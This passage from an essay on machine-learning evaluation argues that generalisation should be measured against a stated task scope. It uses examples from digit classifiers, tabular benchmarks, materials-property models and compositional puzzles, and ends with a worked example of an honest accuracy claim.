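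This is a good argument against drawing a sharp line around the training data, but a weaker one against scope, which doesn't depend on distance from that data. If the airline's assistant invents a refund rule, it has wrongly answered a question it was supposed to handle, no matter how close the question was to the training data. Changing uses are a reason to revise the scope regularly and date each version, as with an ODD.

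shash42 also warns that developers no longer need a benchmark's questions to train for it, because a description of the questions is enough. A detailed public scope is exactly such a description. For the airline this is mostly an advantage, since a developer who trains on realistic booking questions is improving the product. It becomes a problem when people treat a high score on booking questions as evidence that the model can also handle requests nobody described.

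## How should generalisation be tested and reported for a stated scope?

Developers should test a model on a random sample of the in-scope inputs it will receive in use, and separately on parts of the scope that its training data covers poorly. The sample gives an estimate of accuracy, and the separate tests help show where accuracy differs from that estimate. Developers should report both results and list the untested parts of the scope.

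### What a random split measures

Most test sets come from a random split, in which engineers shuffle a dataset and hold out perhaps a fifth of it. The test error then estimates the model's risk under the distribution that produced the dataset.

A random split can't expose a gap in the dataset, because the test set has the same gap. If every digit in a collection is in pen, the classifier can score 99% on the test set whether it reads most chalk digits or none. In effect, a random split uses the dataset's proportions as the weighting $Q$, which here gives chalk a weight of zero.

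A random split can also make the test too easy. Suppose 500 writers each contributed 100 digits. If engineers pick the test digits at random, almost every writer in the test set is also in the training set, so the test measures how well the classifier reads new digits by familiar writers. A post office needs it to read digits by writers who aren't in the training set. To measure that, the engineers should hold out all the digits by 100 of the writers, which is called a grouped split.

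*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 tabular datasets, such as transaction records, and splits each dataset to match how the model would be used. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same fraud records. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. With a random split, his model could learn from transactions that took place after the ones in the test, and its accuracy would look too high.

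The split can also change which model looks best. On two grouped datasets, the researchers ranked the models once using random splits and once using grouped splits. The Kendall correlations between the two rankings were 0.49 and 0.60. A Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. So about a quarter of the model pairs changed order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

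The newest models in the comparison were tabular foundation models, which take a new table and predict its missing labels without further training. They did best on small tables and with random splits. Older methods, such as boosted decision trees, beat them on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Testing only with random splits would not have revealed the weakness on grouped data. Several of the researchers helped build these models, which makes the unfavourable result more credible.

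### Testing far from the training data

Suppose a team trains a model to describe what a program will do from its code, using only Python examples. Testing on a random split of the data can show that the model works on similar Python programs. If the task covers any program, the team should also test the model on a language such as Java, which is in scope but far from the training data. Success on Java is much stronger evidence that the model can follow programs in general.

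The test set should be as far from the training data as the task's scope allows. If the task covers only Python, for example, Java is out of scope, so the team should test on Python written in a very different style and for different purposes than the training data.

The team can vary the earlier stages too, for example by training on Python and C++, adding Lisp for validation, and keeping Java for the final test. But they can use the Java test only once, or very few times. If they adjust the model after seeing its Java score and then test it on Java again, Java becomes another validation set.

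A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the team builds 20 versions of the model, each averaging 70% accuracy across unfamiliar languages, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between languages. The highest of the 20 Java scores will average about 79%. If scoring above average on Java doesn't predict higher accuracy on other languages, the chosen version's expected accuracy on the next language is still 70%. The team should keep several unfamiliar languages in reserve and test on them sparingly.

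*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* warns that information about the test data can leak into a model through pretraining or model selection. A model pretrained on the public internet has almost certainly seen Java, so leaving Java out of a team's own training data doesn't make Java unfamiliar to the model.

One distant test also covers only part of a scope. Java shares much of its syntax with C++, so a model that handles Java might still fail on Haskell. A Java score doesn't estimate accuracy in use either, unless the users mostly write Java. To estimate that, the team still needs a sample weighted to match actual use.

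Some benchmarks already test models on inputs that differ from the training data in a specified way. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, in which a network must turn simple commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Networks that were almost perfect on random splits failed badly when the test commands used a verb in new combinations or were longer than the training commands. WILDS, a 2021 collection of practical tasks by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, has official splits that test tumour detectors on images from new hospitals and wildlife classifiers on images from new camera locations.

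Networks trained on one example at a time still fail tests like SCAN. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), a network learned to transform shapes on a grid, for instance by moving or reflecting them. It fitted more than 99% of its 1,260 training examples but got none of the 20 test examples right, although the test only combined transformations it had already seen. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), two networks took a similar test with 2,000 one-dimensional puzzles. One network got 1 completely right and the other got 20.

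The second experiment also shows how much the scoring rule matters. The same two networks scored 67.7% and 75.5% when judged by the share of individual cells they filled in correctly.

Networks sometimes generalise across a whole scope after training on only part of it. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to work out a linear function from examples. Each function was a weighted sum of ten inputs, and its weights defined a direction in ten-dimensional space. The directions of the training functions all lay within some angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction. When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the transformers were accurate on new functions from the training region but less accurate outside it. Above about 120°, they were accurate on functions in every direction.

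This is a smaller extrapolation than it seems from the angle, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions are within 120° of any given one. The training region therefore already contained most of the scope. Training on exactly half the scope, with $\phi = 90°$, wasn't enough.

Goddard and colleagues also found that scores on the training region can favour the wrong method. When a prompt contained only a few examples, transformers trained on a narrow region beat ordinary least squares within that region. But least squares, unlike those transformers, works equally well in every direction, so a developer who relied on a random split would have picked the method that covers less of the scope.

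### Is a new chemical element a hard test?

People often choose a distant test by intuition, and the intuition can be wrong. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests, each on a group of materials removed from the training data, such as all materials containing magnesium or all crystals with a certain symmetry. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

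They scored the predictions with the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a true energy, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true energies. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse is negative.

Leaving an element out of the training set can be a mild test, even though the model then has no direct data on how that element bonds with others. On the Materials Project, a database with 146,000 entries in this study, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so for 68%. Leaving out a symmetry was an even easier test, and the graph network scored above 0.95 for every space group, the finest of the symmetry categories tested. A slight distortion of a cubic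 crystal gives it a different symmetry, so removing all the cubic crystals still leaves very similar ones in the training set.

The clearest failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and $R^2$ was negative for the first two. Some of the error was systematic. The graph network overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds but still ranked them moderately well, with a correlation of 0.7. A constant error can make $R^2$ negative even when the ranking is perfect. For example, if the true energies are −3, −2 and −1 and the predictions are −2, −1 and 0, $R^2$ is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$. A chemist who only needs to know which of several compounds is most stable could still use such a model.

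To find out why most of the tests were easy, Li and colleagues looked at how the models represent materials. They compressed each material's features into two numbers and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. If the density was above a threshold, they counted the test material as covered.

| Materials left out of training | Share of them covered by the training data |
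|---|---|
| Containing an element from the fifth period | 93% |
| With five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

The rows come from several databases and two kinds of model, so small differences between them mean little. Within a test, though, coverage separated good predictions from bad ones. In the oxygen test, $R^2$ was above 0.9 on the covered materials and close to 0 on the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not match accuracy perfectly, and some well-covered materials still had large errors. Coverage also depends on the chosen threshold and on features that the model may have learned.

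More training data helped only in the easy tests. Errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of hydrogen-free training materials from 10,000 to a million, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. With fluorine left out of training, going from 100 materials to 100,000 also worsened already poor predictions for fluorine compounds. The same models kept improving on ordinary test materials, so testing on a random split would have missed these failures.

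Li and colleagues conclude that most such tests measure interpolation and lead people to overestimate how well models generalise. Whether a result is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. Good results on materials with five or more elements support the claim that a model works on those materials, however close they are to the training data, but they are not evidence about unfamiliar materials in general. Hydrogen and oxygen compounds are in scope for a model of all inorganic crystals, so its developers should report the failures on them separately instead of averaging them with 80 successes.

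Later work is mostly consistent with this. *Advancing Universal Deep Learning for Electronic-Structure Hamiltonian Prediction of Materials* (2025) trained a model on data without neon and found a very small error on a structure that contained it. The researchers credit the model's input, which describes each element by its physical properties instead of an arbitrary label. Conversely, Li and colleagues had found that a language model that reads element names as text did worst on most left-out elements. But the neon result rests on one structure, and neon hardly reacts with anything, so it may be an easy case. The researchers say they still need to run fuller tests.

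Data that fills a gap in the training set can make a large difference, which qualifies the finding about data. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tests predictions of the energy needed to split a crystal and expose a new surface. Models trained on a broad collection of materials scored above 0.88 on $R^2$, while one trained on catalysts scored −2.56, probably because the catalyst data contained no bulk crystals, whose energies the calculation requires. The million materials in the hydrogen test all lacked hydrogen, so that test shows the limits of adding more data of the same kind.

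A model's name can also imply a wider scope than its tests support. People often call models of this type "universal" because their training data includes nearly every element, but *UMA* (2025) points out that they may still do badly on molecules or surfaces. This is partly because chemists use different reference calculations for molecules and bulk materials, so the target values differ as well as the inputs.

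### Right answers for a narrow reason

Even a perfect score on a test far from the training data may be a poor predictor of the score on the next test. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, made puzzles in which a network sees a coloured object on a black canvas and must draw the canvas after the object moves. Two shapes, two colours and two directions gave eight combinations, four of which were in the training set. The hardest test used a blue cross moving left. The networks had seen blue objects, crosses and moves to the left, but never any two of these together.

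An answer counted as right only if every pixel was correct. Three standard networks, and a fourth designed to pick out objects, produced no correct pictures on this test. One of the networks Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed got 100%.

By design, this network could only rearrange whole rows and columns of pixels, which suits an object sliding left or up. When the puzzle changed so that objects rotated instead, the same network no longer generalised in any meaningful way. It was also possible to trace which input pixel the network copied to each position. In the sliding puzzle, it moved the object correctly but also moved much of the background, so it hadn't separated the two. This can't be seen in the output because the background is plain black.

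Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that accuracy on held-out combinations is not enough to show that a network has learned parts it can reuse. I agree, but the 100% is still a real result for its scope, a single object sliding six pixels across a black canvas. Under a definition based on scope, generalisation is measured by right answers, however the network produces them. How it produces them matters when somebody wants to rely on the network in untested conditions. Here, it suggests testing a patterned canvas, or a second object that is supposed to stay still, because moving whole rows would spoil either picture.

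### Right once or right every time

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same inputs each time. Suppose model A always fails the same 3 questions out of 100 and answers the rest correctly, while model B has a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt. Both have an accuracy of 97%. If we ask every question four times and require four right answers, A still scores 97%, but B scores $0.97^4$, or 88.5%.

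*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a family, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

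Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore gives extra weight to questions that models are more likely to get wrong. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means these figures don't measure accuracy on easy questions in general. The scores would probably be higher on a random sample of the easy questions people ask.

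Whether to report the average or the stricter figure depends on how the model will be used. A librarian who checks every answer can work with model B, because they can try again when an answer is wrong. Someone automating a payment system needs the model to be right every time, including when a customer words the request differently.

### What 300 tests without a failure show

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 random in-scope inputs and it gets all of them right. If its true error rate is $e$, the chance of this happening is $(1-e)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

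$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a model makes no errors in 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%, because a model with a higher true rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

The bound applies only to the weighting that produced the sample. Suppose 280 of the 300 digits were written in pen and 20 in pencil. The bound for pencil alone is $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%, so an office that receives mostly pencil can't use the 1% figure. The sample gives no bound for chalk, because a classifier that misread every chalk digit would have got the same result.

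A random sample can also miss rare inputs it was supposed to include. If one digit in 200 is a seven with a crossbar, the chance that none of the 300 is a crossed seven is $0.995^{300}$, or about 22%. A classifier that always misreads crossed sevens would have an error rate of at least 0.5%, which is consistent with the bound. In a country where most people cross their sevens, it would misread most sevens.

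The calculation also assumes that the 300 inputs are independent. If 30 people wrote ten digits each, and the classifier tends to classify either all of a person's digits correctly or none of them, the test is closer to 30 observations than to 300. If it always does so, the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Random splits of grouped data have the same problem. Collecting one digit from each of 300 writers avoids it.

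The same arithmetic applies to a score of zero. The network in *Compositional-ARC* got none of 20 test examples right, so its true accuracy on such examples could be as high as 14%. The network clearly failed, but 20 examples are too few to justify the precision of "0.0%".

### Inputs from outside the scope

Suppose a digit classifier is right on 98% of in-scope inputs, and 5% of the inputs it receives in use are out of scope. The system can still handle such an input acceptably, for example by rejecting it. If it does this for a share $a$ of the out-of-scope inputs, the share of all inputs that it handles correctly is

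$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05\,a.$$

This is 93.1% if $a = 0$ and 98.1% if $a = 1$. More tests on in-scope inputs can't narrow this range.

This overall figure covers everything the system receives, but it is a poor measure of generalisation because it mixes the ability to read digits with the ability to reject out-of-scope inputs. A classifier that reads 96% of digits correctly and rejects every out-of-scope input scores 96.2%, while one that reads 98% correctly and rejects nothing scores 93.1%. The first may well be the better product, but it is worse at reading digits, and anyone who wants to know how well a model performs its task needs to see that.

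A safety assessment should still cover out-of-scope inputs, because a wrong answer can do harm whether or not the input was in scope. For example, a digit classifier reading a hospital form could misread "5U", meaning 5 units, as 50 and endanger the patient, even though letters are outside its scope. The EU's AI Act reflects the same concern in its requirement to consider foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems.

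Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose the developer adds a detector that rejects 80% of out-of-scope inputs. It also mistakenly rejects 5% of in-scope inputs, whether or not the classifier would have read them correctly. A clerk handles the rejected inputs.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Digit read correctly | 93.1% | 88.4% |
| Digit rejected by mistake | 0% | 4.8% |
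| Out-of-scope input rejected | 0% | 4.0% |
| Wrong answer accepted | 6.9% | 2.8% |

The overall figure falls from 93.1% to 92.4%, because the detector rejects so many good digits. But the share of inputs that produce a wrong answer falls by more than half. For the hospital, fewer wrong answers are probably worth the clerk's extra work. An office sorting advertising leaflets might prefer the classifier without the detector.

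A safety assessment therefore needs to cover at least the share of inputs that are out of scope, what the system does with them, and how much harm each kind of mistake causes. If the hospital introduces a new form with a box for the doctor's initials, the share of letters, which are out of scope, could double overnight while the classifier's accuracy on digits stays the same.

### Two claims from one test

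Suppose the makers of the digit classifier want to sell it to a sorting office. On 1 March they write down its scope, so that they can't trim it after seeing the results. The following week they pick 300 of the office's envelopes at random, each from a different writer, and take one random digit from each. The classifier reads all 300 correctly, 280 in pen and 20 in pencil. They also give it 50 handwritten letters, and it returns a digit for every one. Their advertisement could read:

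> Our classifier generalises to unseen handwriting with over 99% accuracy.

A sound claim from the same data takes longer to read:

> The classifier's task is to name the digit that the writer meant. Its scope, fixed on 1 March, is images of a single handwritten digit. We tested it on 300 digits from different writers, chosen at random from one week's envelopes at one sorting office, and it made no errors. For digits in the proportions found there that week, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1%. Only 20 of the digits were in pencil, and for pencil alone the bound is 14%. We have not tested chalk or paint, which are in scope, and we don't know how many of the writers learned to write abroad. The classifier cannot reject an input, so it returned a digit for all 50 of the alphabet letters we tried, which are out of scope.

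Under Farquhar and Gal's template, the makers would name the kinds of shift they tested. This version also gives the weighting, without which the 1% has no clear meaning. The advertisement omits the sorting office and the week, so readers will apply "over 99%" to whatever handwriting they have in mind. A school that wanted to read sums from photographs of its blackboards might buy the classifier after seeing the advertisement, but with the longer claim it would know to try some chalk digits first.
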